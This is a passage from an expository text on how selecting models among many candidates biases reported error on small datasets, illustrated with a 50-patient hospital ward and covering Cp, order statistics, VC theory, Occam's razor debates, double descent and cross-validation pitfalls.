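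If all the features are useless, each step along the list lowers the sum of squared errors by σ² on average and adds 2σ² to the penalty, so the Cp score tends to rise. If the eleventh feature happens to fit the noise well, it can enter only with the ten before it, which usually raise the score by more than the eleventh lowers it, whereas in a free search the staff could pick that feature alone.

Tibshirani and Rosset proved that a nested search with no signal has fewer than 10 excess degrees of freedom, however many features are on the list. Its excess optimism is therefore below 20σ². A free search over 200 uncorrelated features, with at least 200 cases, has an excess optimism of about 166σ².

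The bound of 10 is loose. The scores along the list form a random walk, and for long lists the standard formulas for its maximum give about 1.6 excess degrees of freedom, or 3.3σ². The staff would keep fewer than one useless feature on average.

The ranking has to come from something other than the 50 outcomes. If the staff order uncorrelated features by how strongly each one predicts stays in their own records and then use Cp to decide where to stop, they choose the same subset a free search would have found. The excess optimism is again 0.83σ² per feature, even though they compared only 21 models.

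The staff could also keep all 20 features and multiply every coefficient by the same factor between zero and one, chosen to minimise the criterion. Tibshirani and Rosset showed that this has at most two excess degrees of freedom, for any number of features. They also studied soft-thresholding, which moves every estimate towards zero by the same amount and drops those that reach it. This method also has only one number to tune, but in their simulations its excess degrees of freedom appeared to keep growing with the number of estimates when the criterion chose the amount. For uncorrelated features, the lasso is a form of soft-thresholding, so its degrees of freedom no longer match its feature count once the staff tune the penalty on the same data.

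### When some of the features matter

Few wards would collect 20 measurements that were all worthless. Tibshirani and Rosset worked out the simplest case with a real signal, in which the staff decide only whether to add one last feature to a regression. Let u be the feature's true coefficient divided by its standard error. Then

excess degrees of freedom = √2 [φ(√2 − u) + φ(√2 + u)]

For a useless feature, u is zero and the formula gives 0.415, which is 0.83σ² of excess optimism, as before. The formula's value is largest, at about 0.575, when the true coefficient is near the threshold of 1.41 standard errors. It falls to 0.16 at three standard errors and below 0.001 at five, because the staff then include the feature in almost every sample and so do almost no selection.

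A weak but real feature therefore makes the reported error more optimistic than a useless one does. In the ward, the standard error of a standardised feature's coefficient is about 0.42 days. A feature that adds half a day per standard deviation therefore has u of about 1.2 and an excess of 0.57. Many useful features fall in this range when the dataset is small.

Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found a mistake in Tibshirani and Rosset's treatment of the general case. One equation expressed the excess degrees of freedom in terms of the noise alone, leaving out a term that depends on the true signal. This term is zero when there is no signal, so the error does not affect the figure of 0.83σ² or the nested bound. The formula for one last feature does not use the faulty equation, so it is also unaffected.

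Cauchois and colleagues also proved a replacement for the general bound. It increases with the error of the best candidate and with the logarithm of the number of candidates, up to an unspecified constant. For the ward, this logarithm is 13.9 for all subsets and 3.0 for a nested list. They conclude that the paper's main results on choosing subsets hold with a few changes.

However, the original paper makes one false claim, that a search over all subsets, with any fixed penalty per feature, never uses more than 2.29p degrees of freedom beyond the number of features it keeps. The proof relies on the faulty step, and Tibshirani's exact formula contradicts the claim when there is signal. If a feature's true coefficient and the threshold are both ten standard errors, that feature alone adds about four of these extra degrees of freedom.

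### The best of many equal models

The same bias appears when the candidates are finished models and the staff only test them. Suppose they have several classifiers that predict whether a patient will stay longer than a week, and every one of them is wrong for 30% of new patients. They test each on 50 patients. A single model's measured error rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7/50) = 6.5 percentage points

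If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true rate, and the best of 100 is 2.51 below. The staff would therefore report an error of about 20% for the best of ten, which is 10 points too low, and about 14% for the best of 100, which is 16 points too low. (An exact calculation using whole patients gives 15 points instead of 16.) With 500 test patients, the gaps are about 3 and 5 points.

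The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases but grows slowly with the number of models. Going from ten models to 100 raises it by about 60%, while cutting the test set from 500 patients to 50 makes it more than three times as large. Comparing ten models on 50 patients can therefore be more misleading than comparing 100 models on 500.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, turned this reasoning into a general theory. An order statistic is a value defined by its rank in a sample, such as the largest. They approximate the expected largest of K independent standard normal draws by

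S(K) = Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. This gives 1.64 for ten models and 2.58 for 100, slightly above the exact values, and they chose it to be cautious. Multiplying S(K) by the spread of the scores gives the lead that the best of K equally good models should have by chance. If the observed winner leads by less, the data give no reason to think it is better than the rest.

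They tested this on simulated data with 100 cases, scoring each model by leave-one-out cross-validation. The K candidates were a model with no features and K − 1 models with one feature each. When every feature was useless, the best model's average lead across 100 repetitions closely matched the formula. When one feature was useful, the bias was negligible for two candidates and grew with K. With 100 candidates, it remained a problem until the useful feature's correlation with the outcome passed about 0.3. The chosen model always predicted almost as well as the best available one, so in this experiment the search mainly biased the reported performance.

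### Correlated scores

Scores from the same 50 patients are rarely independent. Most of the classifiers will probably misclassify a patient with an unusual illness, and subsets that share age and temperature will make similar predictions. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each score has a part shared by all models and a part specific to its own model. The shared part doesn't affect which model scores best, so the gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of ten models scores 5 points too high instead of 10. With a correlation of 0.9, the gaps for ten and 100 models fall to about 3 and 5 points, the same as for independent scores on 500 patients.

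The reported figure is still imprecise when the models' scores are correlated. If the 50 test patients happen to be easy to classify, every model's score will be too good, including the winner's. This error is equally likely in either direction, so it is not optimism, but its standard deviation is about 6 points when the correlation is 0.9.

McLatchie and Vehtari's formula assumes that the models' scores are independent. Because they estimate the spread from the observed scores, the method accounts for correlation that all the models share equally, but not for clusters of similar models. They report that it somewhat underestimated the bias when the models made very similar predictions.

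Order statistics also leave out part of the bias when the staff fit and score the models on the same patients. In the example with 20 useless features, the winning score is 5.2σ² too low compared with the empty model, but the total gap is 16.6σ², because the features that look best by chance also harm true performance the most. McLatchie and Vehtari allow for this by multiplying their estimate by 1.5, a factor they describe as a heuristic. They base it on a correlation of about −0.8 between cross-validation scores and true performance, which another researcher observed in a single example.

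The gap also depends on how close the candidates are. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments in which researchers pick the best of several options and report its measured effect, found that the bias was largest with small samples, high noise and near-ties. The bias faded as one option became clearly better than the others. Parsimony is also used to choose between candidates when they are nearly tied.

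A stepwise search repeats the selection many times. In forward search, the staff start with no features, add the one that improves the score most, then add the one that improves it most in combination with the first, and so on. McLatchie and Vehtari warn that the bias is likely to accumulate over these steps. They simulated 100 features, 15 of which mattered, with 100, 200 and 400 cases. The bias was worst when there were as many features as cases, and they judged it negligible once there were more than four cases per feature, whereas the ward has two and a half.

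## Whether simplicity itself protects against overfitting

On the ward's 50 records, a useless feature makes predictions worse whether the staff chose it in advance or found it by searching. That result is for linear regression with well-behaved noise, but defenders of Ockham's razor want a reason to prefer the simpler model whatever the method or the source of the data. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a reason exists, and some of their arguments are much weaker with only 50 noisy cases.

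### A guarantee that weakens with flexibility

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid the foundation of statistical learning theory by bounding the gap between apparent and true error for a procedure that chooses among many prediction rules. Suppose the ward now predicts whether a patient will stay longer than a week, so the error is the share of patients it misclassifies. A class is the set of all rules a method could return. One example is the set of all linear rules on age and temperature, which predict a long stay when a weighted sum of the two passes a threshold.

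The VC dimension of a class of rules measures its flexibility as the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three suitably placed patients in all eight ways but can never do this for four, so linear rules on two features have a VC dimension of 3. Linear rules on p features have a VC dimension of p + 1.

For a class with VC dimension d and n independent cases from one source, the theory gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

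|true error − apparent error| ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ))/n)

where C is a fixed constant. The bound holds for every rule in the class at once, so it also covers the rule that the staff picked for its low apparent error.

With C set to 1 for illustration and 95% confidence, the margin for 50 patients is 35 percentage points with two features and 69 with 20. If the apparent error rate is 10%, the true rate could be as high as 45% with two features and 79% with 20. Tossing a coin gives an error rate of 50%. Narrowing the margin to ten percentage points would take about 600 patients for two features and 2,400 for 20. The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for the worst possible source of data.

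A tight margin on an error estimate also doesn't mean the error is low. A rule that predicts a short stay for everyone has a fairly reliable error estimate but may be useless.

Vapnik's answer was structural risk minimisation. Before seeing the outcomes, the staff arrange several classes in a sequence and give each a weight w, with the weights adding up to no more than one. They then choose the rule with the lowest value of

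apparent error + C √((d + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/w))/n)

Suppose researchers rank the 20 features in advance and give equal weight to the 21 nested classes. With C still at 1, the penalty is 0.43 for the first two features and 0.74 for all 20. The 20-feature rule is chosen only if it misclassifies at least 16 fewer of the 50 patients than the two-feature rule. If the two-feature rule gets 15 wrong, the larger rule cannot be chosen even if it fits the data perfectly.

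The weights also raise the penalty when more rules are searched. If the staff consider all 190 pairs of features, each pair gets 1/190 of the weight that the single ranked pair had, and the penalty for a two-feature rule rises from 0.43 to 0.53. This is about the same as the penalty for a rule on the first seven ranked features.

### A strategy, not a sign of truth

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) examines what these guarantees justify. They apply to classes of rules, not to single rules. A class of ten very complicated rules, written down before anyone sees the data, has a strong guarantee because it has only ten members. The computer scientist Judea Pearl pointed out in 1978 that the guarantee comes from the number of hypotheses and that their simplicity is incidental.

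The number of adjustable parameters can also be a poor guide to VC dimension. Rules based on the sign of sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension, because some value of α can produce any labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points. For linear rules, the theory supports using fewer features only because VC dimension rises with the number of features.

By the no-free-lunch theorems, every learning method does badly on some sources of data where another method does well. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos concluded in 1999 that no general argument can show simpler models to be more accurate, since for every domain where they are, there is another where they are not. He added that learning theory does not help in choosing the small class. Sterkenburg accepts both points. The guarantee is relative to the class, so the staff have to know from elsewhere that the class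 contains a decent rule.

If so, a preference for simplicity might help only where the truth is simple, and the philosopher John Norton holds roughly this view. In a sequel with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) replies with an argument from luckiness, adapted from Peter Grünwald's work on data compression. In the ward, fitting all 20 features gives a margin of 0.69. Structural risk minimisation lowers it to 0.43 if the first two features are enough and raises it to 0.74 if all 20 are needed. The staff could gain much more than they risk losing, without having to know which case they are in. On this account, preferring simple models on small samples is a good strategy even when the process behind the data is complicated, though this doesn't make simple models more likely to be true.

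With 50 patients, the argument supports a preference for simpler classes but little else, since every margin is above 0.4. Sterkenburg illustrates it with samples of 1,000 to 50,000. He adds that staff who end up with a high apparent error, or with a class far down the sequence, learn that they chose their classes badly and can start again. But starting again on the same 50 records adds another round of selection, which the original guarantee does not cover. He also leaves open whether cross-validation, the method most researchers would use here, has a comparable guarantee.

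The online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016) favours a different defence, the philosopher Kevin Kelly's argument that always holding the simplest theory compatible with the evidence leads to the truth faster. This argument applies when data keep arriving, but the ward has to choose now.

### Forster and Sober's argument from AIC

In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober tried to justify the preference for simpler models by their predictive accuracy. They used AIC, which subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each adjustable parameter. Under AIC, a simple family of curves can have better expected predictions than a complex one that fits the data slightly better. This gives a scientist a reason to prefer the simple family without assuming that nature is simple.

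The preference for simpler models is strongest when data are scarce. In the ward, AIC penalizes the 18 extra features by 18 units of log-likelihood, or 0.36 per patient, so the larger model has to make each recorded stay about 43% more probable on average to match the smaller model's AIC. With 5,000 patients, the required improvement would be only 0.36%. Plain AIC's penalty is too small for a few dozen cases, so a small sample calls for even more parsimony than the formula provides.

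Forster and Sober saw a puzzle in their own argument. The staff could fit all 20 features, then treat the resulting equation, with its coefficients now fixed, as a family with a single member and no adjustable parameters. It would then receive no complexity penalty under AIC. The puzzle is resolved, as Sterkenburg explains for structural risk minimisation, because the guarantee covers only families chosen before seeing the data, which excludes an equation fitted to those data. The same restriction applies whenever the staff use AIC to search, which is why excess optimism appears.

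Philosophers now generally think that AIC has limited lessons for science as a whole. For example, it does not explain why astronomers should have preferred Copernicus's theory to Ptolemy's. This does not weaken the case for using AIC on hospital wards, where the aim is prediction.

### Is it the searching that does the damage?

Domingos's second objection, in *Beyond Occam's Razor*, is that the razor has a poor record because it ignores the search process. Penalties on complexity in effect assume that the method searched the whole space of hypotheses, when it may have tried very few. His later article *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* concludes that a method that tries few hypotheses from a large space is less likely to overfit than one that tries many from a small space.

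The ward's numbers partly support his view. When a three-feature model is chosen by searching all subsets of 20 useless features, its training error understates its prediction error by as much as that of a regression on more than 11 features fixed in advance. Counting the features in the final model misses most of this bias.

Searching among subsets of features cannot fully explain overfitting. A regression on all 20 useless features involves no choice among subsets, yet it raises the total true error by 20σ², compared with 11.4σ² for the subset search. Domingos could reply that least squares also searches, through every possible combination of 20 coefficients, and this seems right. But then extra features widen the search unless something else restrains it, so with least squares, using fewer features is one way of searching less.

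Decision trees, which classify a case by a series of yes-or-no questions, make it possible to test the effect of a model's size separately from the effect of how the model was found. For many real-world problems, *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* sampled trees that were consistent with the training data and found that smaller trees tended to be more accurate. The sampling was designed to cover the whole range of consistent trees, so the advantage is hard to attribute to one algorithm's way of searching. The study covered only decision trees, and it does not show how much smaller size helps when the smaller model fits the data worse.

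### When there are more features than cases

A model's predictions can improve again when it is made much more flexible, contrary to the assumption so far that more flexibility eventually means more overfitting. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with data from a third-degree polynomial and candidate curves of degree one, three, 20 and 1,000. The third-degree curve predicts well and the twentieth-degree curve badly, but the curve of degree 1,000 predicts well again. Researchers call this double descent because, as flexibility increases, the error falls, rises to a peak, and falls a second time.

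Linear regression shows why. With more than 50 features (again leaving out the constant), infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce all 50 stays exactly. Minimum-norm least squares picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Let the features be independent, normal and standardised, let s be the variance in stays that the included features explain, and let σ² be the rest. The expected error on new patients is then

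σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2

s(1 − n/p) + σ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2

The first line is the earlier formula for new feature values. In the second line, the first term is the signal lost because the 50 records span only 50 of the p possible directions and give no information about the others. The second term is noise, which shrinks as p grows because the fit spreads it over more and smaller coefficients.

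The table shows the result when only two features carry information, with s = 9 and σ² = 9. The order of the features is fixed in advance.

| Features used | True error (squared days) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 49 |
| 48 | 441 |
| 52 | 459 |
| 60 | 60.5 |
| 100 | 22.7 |
| 200 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 |

With 50 patients, the expected error is infinite at 49, 50 and 51 features. When there are as many features as patients, exactly one set of coefficients fits the data, and some combination of features will barely vary among the patients. Reproducing the noise takes enormous coefficients on that combination, so a new patient with an ordinary value on it gets an absurd prediction. With more features, more than one set of coefficients fits, and it is possible to choose one without such large values.

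The error peaks only for new patients who are not matched to old ones. In the matched group, each new patient has the same features as an old patient, and every model with at least 50 features predicts that old patient's stay. The expected error of these models is therefore always 2σ², or 18, so a criterion that estimates error on matched patients, such as Cp, does not show the second fall in error.

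In this example, the error's second fall ends at 18, the same error as predicting the average stay for everyone. The first minimum, with two features, is about half that. Adding hundreds of useless features brings the error down from its peak mainly by shrinking the coefficients towards zero.

The second fall in error can go below the first minimum if a strong signal is spread across many features. Suppose 100 features contribute equally and together explain 36 squared days of variance, against noise of 9. Predicting the average gives an error of 45, and any regression on one to 48 of the features does worse. The minimum-norm fit on all 100 has an error of about 36. If the same features explain only 9 squared days, that fit has an error of 22.7, against 18 for the average. Here, the fit on all 100 does better than the average only if the features explain more than about two thirds of the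 variation in stays, which few wards could expect. Even when they explain 36 squared days, ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients, would have a lower error of about 32 if the staff knew the best penalty.

The error also depends on how much the features' variances differ. Suppose we add 2,000 useless features, each with a variance of 0.005 instead of 1, to the two informative ones in the table. The minimum-norm fit still reproduces every past stay exactly, but its true error is about 9.7, close to the 9.4 of the two-feature model. If all 2,002 features had the same variance, the error would be 18.0. A low-variance feature needs a large coefficient to affect a prediction, so the fit relies on the two strong features for the general pattern. The weak ones together absorb each past patient's leftover noise, through combinations of values that hardly recur in new patients.

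The resulting predictions are nearly those of ridge regression on the two strong features, with a penalty equal to the total variance of the weak ones, here 10. Statisticians call this implicit regularisation, because it comes from the fitting rule and the scaling of the data rather than from a penalty someone set. If the staff standardised all 2,002 features, as analysts often do, they would remove the differences in scale between features and with them most of the benefit. Correlated features can restore the benefit, since many readings of one patient's pulse behave like a single strong feature.

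### What the critics of parsimony grant

Dubova and colleagues conclude that parsimony is not a universal guide to good models. They distinguish parsimony by components, which means having few meaningful parts such as features or causes, from parsimony by constraints, which means being able to match only a few patterns in the data. A regression on all 20 features with a heavy penalty on its coefficients is parsimonious only in the second sense. That sense is the one that matters for overfitting in a small sample, and reducing the number of features is one way to achieve it.

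Their main argument against a general preference for simplicity is that every simplification is an assumption, which may be wrong. Assuming no effect is sensible for an untested drug if most such drugs do nothing. For aspirin, which has known effects on the body, a model that allows for several side effects may predict better. With only 50 records, though, a wrong assumption can still improve predictions. For example, if a feature lengthens hospital stays by 0.3 days per standard deviation, it is wrong to assume it has no effect, but leaving it out improves the predictions.

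They concede much of this when data are scarce. With few or noisy observations, they write, researchers can often detect only broad patterns such as linear trends, even if the real relationships are more complex. Each added component that is only loosely tied to measurements makes a model harder to fit and its estimates less robust. They also say that parsimony helps when the simplifying assumptions are reliable.

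They don't treat parsimony as the only remedy, and they cite double descent as evidence that extremely flexible models can extract reliable information from a small number of observations. In the ward calculations this is possible, but only with a strong signal or a helpful spread of variances, and the staff can't confirm either from 50 records. Their suggestion to combine many models, as climate scientists do, suits a small sample better because averaging with weights fixed in advance doesn't require selecting a model. Their proposal to start with a complex model and then compress it into a simple one is less useful to the ward, since their example drew on roughly 40 million recorded moral decisions.

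Dubova and colleagues leave open how well very flexible models carry over to entirely new settings. Simple models can fail there too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, modelled learning as choosing the predictor p with the lowest value of

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N the number of cases, and D the extra bits per case caused by its imperfect predictions. When N is small the first term dominates, and the simplest adequate predictor wins. They tested this with neural networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, and small watermarks were a predictive clue that took many examples to memorise. The networks changed the clues they relied on in the order the theory predicted.

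Scarce data thus kept the networks from memorising watermarks but also pushed them towards colour. A ward with 50 records from one winter could likewise end up with a simple rule that works only in winter. Cross-validation on those records would not expose the problem, because every held-out patient comes from the same winter.

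## Simulated data, where the true error is known

The exact formulas for the harm done by a search apply to linear regression, mostly with uncorrelated features and a criterion such as Cp. No such formulas exist for the more flexible classifiers, tuned by cross-validation, that researchers with small datasets often use. These researchers can still measure the harm by generating their own data and testing each chosen model on thousands of new cases.

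### Tuning past the best point

Cawley and Talbot built an artificial problem with two features and two classes. Each case comes from one of four equally likely normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. The positive class has distributions centred at (0.4, 0.7) and (−0.3, 0.7), and the negative class has distributions centred at (−0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3). Because the distributions of the two classes overlap, even the best possible classifier gets about 12.38% of new cases wrong.

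Their classifier, kernel ridge regression, compares a new case x with every past case i and computes the score

f(x) = b + Σ αᵢ exp(−η₁(x₁ − xᵢ₁)² − η₂(x₂ − xᵢ₂)²)

The model predicts the positive class when the score is zero or more. Fitting finds b and one weight αᵢ per past case, under a penalty of strength λ that keeps the score from changing too sharply. A past case has less influence the further away it is, and the scales η₁ and η₂ set how quickly that influence fades along each feature. A scale of zero removes its feature from the model, so tuning the scales is a gradual form of feature selection.

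Cawley and Talbot first checked that a model of this kind could solve the problem. They fitted it to 4,096 cases, chose the hyper-parameters that minimised the true error, and got an error rate of 12.50%. Since this type of model is adequate, a much higher error rate from the same method on a small sample is caused by too little data for fitting and tuning.

They then generated 1,000 training sets of 64 cases each. For each set, an optimiser adjusted λ, η₁ and η₂ step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validation error, measured as the average squared difference between the score and the class, coded +1 or −1. They also calculated the true error along the way. Averaged over the 1,000 sets, the cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted chance patterns in the 64 cases.

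The search adjusted only three hyper-parameters, and both features carried information, so overfitting in model selection does not require useless features or a search through subsets. The average rise was small; the plot of the averages runs only from 0.20 to 0.23. On one training set that Cawley and Talbot show separately, the rise was much larger, and stopping the search early would have given a better model.

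According to Schneider and colleagues, the computer scientist Andrew Ng had already pointed out in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error need not have the lowest true error. Ng proposed choosing a model some way down the ranking. On noisy artificial data, this worked better than choosing the top-ranked model, but it could be too cautious when there was little noise.

### Why a biased criterion can choose better

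Cawley and Talbot attribute the late rise in true error to the variance of the selection criterion. The criterion's bias matters less, because the criterion is used only to rank models.

Suppose the ward is predicting which patients will stay longer than a week. One subset of features has a true error of 25% and another has 30%. Criterion A is right on average, but each of its scores has a standard deviation of six percentage points. Criterion B overstates both errors by ten points on average, with a standard deviation of two. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 8.5 points under A and 2.8 under B. Criterion A therefore picks the worse subset 28% of the time, and B 4%.

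Criterion B is better for choosing the subset, but A estimates the error more accurately. The expected squared error (squared bias plus variance) is 36 squared percentage points for A and 104 for B. The staff should therefore choose the subset with B but should not publish B's score.

Cawley and Talbot illustrate the same point by plotting two hypothetical criteria against a hyper-parameter. The clearly biased criterion's lowest points are closer to the setting with the lowest true error than the other criterion's are.

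Low variance helps only if the criterion's bias is roughly equal for all candidates. If B overstated the error of the better subset by seven points more than that of the worse one, it would select the worse subset 76% of the time. Apparent error has unequal bias because it underestimates the true error by more with every added feature.

### Models that are too simple as well as too complex

To isolate the effect of the criterion's variance, Cawley and Talbot fixed the training set at 256 cases and gave both features the same scale, which left two hyper-parameters, λ and η. They fitted a model at every point on a fine grid of λ and η, then scored all the models on each of 100 separate validation sets of 64 cases. Because the fitted models stayed the same, any change in which one scored best came from the validation cases alone.

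The score was a smoothed error rate, in which a case near the boundary counts as a partial error. Averaged over the 100 validation sets, it was roughly unbiased, closely matching the true error across the whole grid, and had a single clear minimum. On individual sets, the scores were much more irregular, and the minimum fell in different places. Cawley and Talbot plot the models with the lowest score on each of six validation sets. These range from severely underfitted, with a boundary too smooth to follow the four clouds, to severely overfitted, with a boundary that bends around individual cases.

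They had made the validation set small to give the criterion a high variance. With 256 validation cases, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones. They also lay in a broad region where even settings some distance from the best predict well, and few of the chosen models had an unusually high true error. This change is roughly what sampling theory predicts. For a model that misclassifies 12.4% of new cases, the measured error rate has a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points on 64 cases and 2.1 on 256.

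These results complicate the case for parsimony, because choosing the simpler of two models with similar scores helps when noise has favoured an overfitted model but does harm when noise has favoured an underfitted one. A larger validation set helps in both cases, but with 50 patients the staff can enlarge it only by shrinking the training set. Cross-validation eases this trade-off but doesn't remove the noise.

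### Error estimates on data with no signal

Cawley and Talbot's simulations mainly concern how tuning affects the true error. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, studied the error a researcher would report. They worked at the US National Cancer Institute on microarray data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients.

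The simulation used at least 1,000 datasets, each with 6,000 features and 40 cases, 20 in each class. Every feature was random noise with the same distribution in both classes, so any classifier has a true error of 50%.

Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier. The first, shrunken centroids, averages the features in each class and assigns a new case to the class with the nearest average. A setting called Δ pulls both class averages towards the overall average, and a feature drops out once its class averages reach the overall average, so tuning Δ means choosing how many features to keep. They tried values from 0.01 to 1 and kept the one with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error. When two values tied, they took the larger, which keeps fewer features.

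The second was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with the widest possible margin. It used the three features that differed most between the classes, which Varma and Simon reselected in every fold without the left-out case. They used leave-one-out cross-validation over a grid to tune two settings, the penalty for misclassified cases and the flexibility of the boundary.

To measure the true error, they tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new cases.

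| Classifier | Average error estimate after tuning | Average true error | Datasets with an error estimate below 30% | Datasets with an error estimate more than 20 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| SVM | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% | 25.3% |

(For the SVM, Varma and Simon give 22.2% in their results table but 38% in their abstract.)

Without tuning, such low error estimates would be rare. If 40 predictions were independent coin tosses, fewer than 30% would be wrong in only about 0.3% of datasets. Cross-validated predictions are not independent, so the figure for an untuned classifier is higher, but probably far below a fifth.

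The SVM result shows that error estimates can be too low even when features are chosen correctly inside each fold. Tuning two settings on the same 40 cases still lowered the average error estimate by more than eight points. The researchers note that they may have reduced the bias by simplifying the published method they were imitating, which searched over more options. Because every model in the experiment was equally useless, the results support the reporting claim but can't show whether models with fewer features predict better.

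Varma and Simon offer a simple explanation. Suppose K settings all have the same true error, and each error estimate is equally likely to fall above or below it. The probability that the lowest of the K estimates is below the true error is then

1 − (1/2)ᴷ

With ten settings, this is 99.9%. The formula assumes independent estimates, which is unrealistic when researchers score all the settings on the same cases. It also doesn't measure the size of the gap.

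Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it matters whether models are tested on the same items. They scored a set of fixed models on every item in a dataset, treated the results as the true error rates, and then simulated selection on small random samples of items. With eight classifiers of handwritten digits and a budget of 64 test items, the best score was too good by 1.9 percentage points when all the classifiers were tested on the same 64 items, and by 17.3 points when each had its own eight items. Across all their comparisons, the optimism was typically about a fifth as large with shared items. Much of the advantage comes from testing each model on more items, but sharing items also makes the scores rise and fall together.

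They also proved that if M models have unbiased scores and no two scores are negatively correlated, the best score is on average too good by at most (M − 1)/M times the square root of the sum of the variances. For ten classifiers with a true error of 30%, all tested on the ward's 50 patients, this limit is 18 points. That is far above the five points expected for normal scores with a correlation of 0.75, because the limit has to hold even for the worst possible distribution.

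### An error estimate that is too high

Varma and Simon repeated their experiment with nested cross-validation, leaving out one case at a time in the outer loop, which measures the error. On the data with no signal, the error estimate for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, against a true error of 50%. For the SVM, on data in which ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes by one standard deviation, the estimate averaged 35.3% and the true error averaged 32.0%.

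Nested cross-validation removed the downward bias, but its error estimates were slightly too high. Varma and Simon attribute the overestimate to the outer loop, which trains each classifier on 39 cases instead of 40. That could explain part of the gap for the SVM, but not the result for shrunken centroids, because with no signal the true error is 50% at any sample size.

A more likely cause is leave-one-out itself. A classifier that finds nothing useful in the features might always predict the larger class. In a dataset of 20 positive and 20 negative cases, leaving out a positive case makes the negative class larger, so the classifier predicts negative and is wrong. Leaving out a negative case makes it wrongly predict positive, so the error estimate is 100%. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) showed that this effect raises the error estimate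 in small, balanced datasets with a weak signal.

Parker and colleagues note that a classifier that assigns cases to the nearest class average and ignores class sizes avoids this form of the problem. It still has a related one. The average of the class that lost a case is based on 19 cases instead of 20, so it is slightly noisier and tends to lie further from any new case. With 6,000 useless features and no shrinkage, the left-out case ends up nearer the wrong class about 62% of the time. Shrinkage reduces this towards 50%, so an average of 54.2% is not surprising.

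Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, found that the effect can be large with other classifiers. They fitted penalised logistic regression to random data and measured the probability that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one. This should average 0.5, but leave-one-out gave 0.23. It gave 0.48 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and for a method that averages the five most similar cases. Removing one random case of the opposite class to the held-out case from each training set corrected the problem. The effect grew as the signal weakened. Nested cross-validation does not prevent it if either loop leaves out one case at a time.

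A nested leave-one-out estimate is therefore safer for the ward than the lowest score from a search, but it may make a weak model look worse than it is.

### Sample size and features chosen on all the data

Varma and Simon used one sample size, but Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) varied it in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*. They first reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people (median 80 participants). Studies with fewer participants reported higher accuracy, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70. More data should improve predictions, so they asked whether flawed validation could explain the pattern.

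They generated datasets of 20 to 1,000 cases, half in each class, with 50 features of pure noise, and ran every analysis 50 times at each size. One analysis combined an SVM with a method that repeatedly discards the feature the SVM relies on least. The other was simpler: it kept the ten features with the largest class differences, measured by a t-test, and fitted a logistic regression. They compared several ways of estimating the error, which differed in which steps used the held-out cases:

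| Steps that used all the cases, including those held out | Error estimate on pure noise (true error 50%) |
|---|---|
| Feature selection and tuning | Well below 50%, most of all in small samples, and still too low at 1,000 cases |
| Feature selection only | Significantly below 50% at every sample size |
| Tuning only | Significantly below 50% at 56% of sample sizes for the SVM and 2% for logistic regression |
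| Neither (nested cross-validation, or a separate test set) | Not significantly different from 50% at 96.5% of sample sizes |

Choosing features on all the data caused most of the underestimate of the error. In the simpler analysis, the ten of the 50 useless features with the largest class differences have class averages about 1.7 standard errors apart, which is half a standard deviation with 50 cases. Because the researchers computed these differences from all 50 cases, the differences also appear, on average, in the held-out cases, like the chance link between potassium and long stays.

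By a rough calculation, a simple classifier that weights each of the ten chosen features by its class difference should have a cross-validated error estimate of about 29% with 50 cases and 45% with 1,000. The gap between the estimate and the true error shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, which is why Vabalas and colleagues could still detect it at 1,000.

Tuning offers fewer chances to fit noise than feature selection does. There are about 10.3 billion ways to pick ten features from 50, but the researchers tried only 49 combinations of settings for the SVM and 20 for logistic regression. Many of these settings also give similar predictions, so their scores rise and fall together. When the researchers fixed the sample at 100 cases and enlarged the grid of settings, the bias grew for the SVM but not for logistic regression.

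Vabalas and colleagues caution that tuning could matter more in analyses that rely less on feature selection. Varma and Simon's results support this, since tuning alone made their error estimates 8 to 12 points too low. With shrunken centroids, however, the tuned setting also controlled the number of features.

At 100 cases, raising the number of candidate features from 20 to 200 also increased the bias for both classifiers. The ratio of candidates to cases predicted well how low the error estimate would be, but the final model's size would not have, because the t-test analysis always kept ten features.

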